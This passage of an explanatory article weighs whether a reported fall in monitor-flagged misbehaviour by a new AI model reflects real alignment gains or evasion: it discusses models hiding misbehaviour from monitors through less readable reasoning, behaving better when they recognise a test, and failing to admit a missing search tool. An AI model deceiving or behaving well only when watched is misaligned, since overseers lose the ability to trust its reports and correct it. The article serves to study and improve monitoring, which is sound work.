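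A third model provides some support for OpenAI's conclusion. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, had 42 severe flags on 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol is much less able than Astra to control its written reasoning. When told to reason in a particular way, it did so in 23% of moderate-length cases, compared with 61% for Astra and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lower flag count is therefore harder to attribute to hidden reasoning. But chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, and OpenAI did not report how well monitors detect GPT-6 Sol's misbehaviour in ordinary conditions.

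### The dispute over deception

The online commentary *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* accepts that the simulated coding tasks look like evidence of real progress. But it notes that flags for deception fell about fivefold while severe flags overall fell by only about half, and it attributes the extra drop to Astra "not getting caught". If deception had halved, a fivefold fall in flags would mean the monitor's sensitivity to deception was 40% of its former level, assuming no false positives.

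However, there is no particular reason to expect deception to fall at the same rate as other misbehaviour. In an OpenAI test where the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. A grader can check for the admission by reading only the final message, so less readable reasoning cannot explain the difference.

Astra may instead have behaved better because it recognised the test. Even in the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. But this would not exclude cases where a model recognised the test and its reasoning didn't show it.

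The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has also questioned OpenAI's conclusion. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes his view that OpenAI seems to have been "papering over specific problems", because some misbehaviours fell to almost zero. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques and also appeared in the simulated tasks and deception tests. According to the same commentary, Greenblatt objected that such simulations depend on the quality of the monitoring and cannot tell a model that behaves well from one that misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. He still guessed that Astra was better aligned than Sol.

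### Measurements that would decide

OpenAI could resolve much of this by measuring the monitor's error rates on each model. If people reviewed all 107 severe flags without knowing which model had produced each one, they would learn how many were false.

Measuring the monitor's sensitivity for each model would require matched cases, in which both models are known to have done the same kind of thing, such as using a key without permission. Reviewers would have to identify these cases from the record of actions rather than from the monitor's flags. If the monitor's true sensitivity were 80% for Sol and 37% for Astra, about 25 cases from each model would usually be enough to reveal the difference. Finding that many would be harder, since a random sample of 1,000 tasks might contain only one severe case. Asking the models to misbehave would produce cases faster, but those might be easier or harder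 for the monitor to catch than spontaneous ones.

An easier check would be to rerun the monitor on both sets of transcripts with the reasoning removed. If Astra still had about half as many severe flags, its less readable reasoning probably wouldn't explain the drop. If the gap disappeared, that explanation would become much more plausible. This check would work best for actions such as deleting files, and would miss any deception that shows only in the reasoning.
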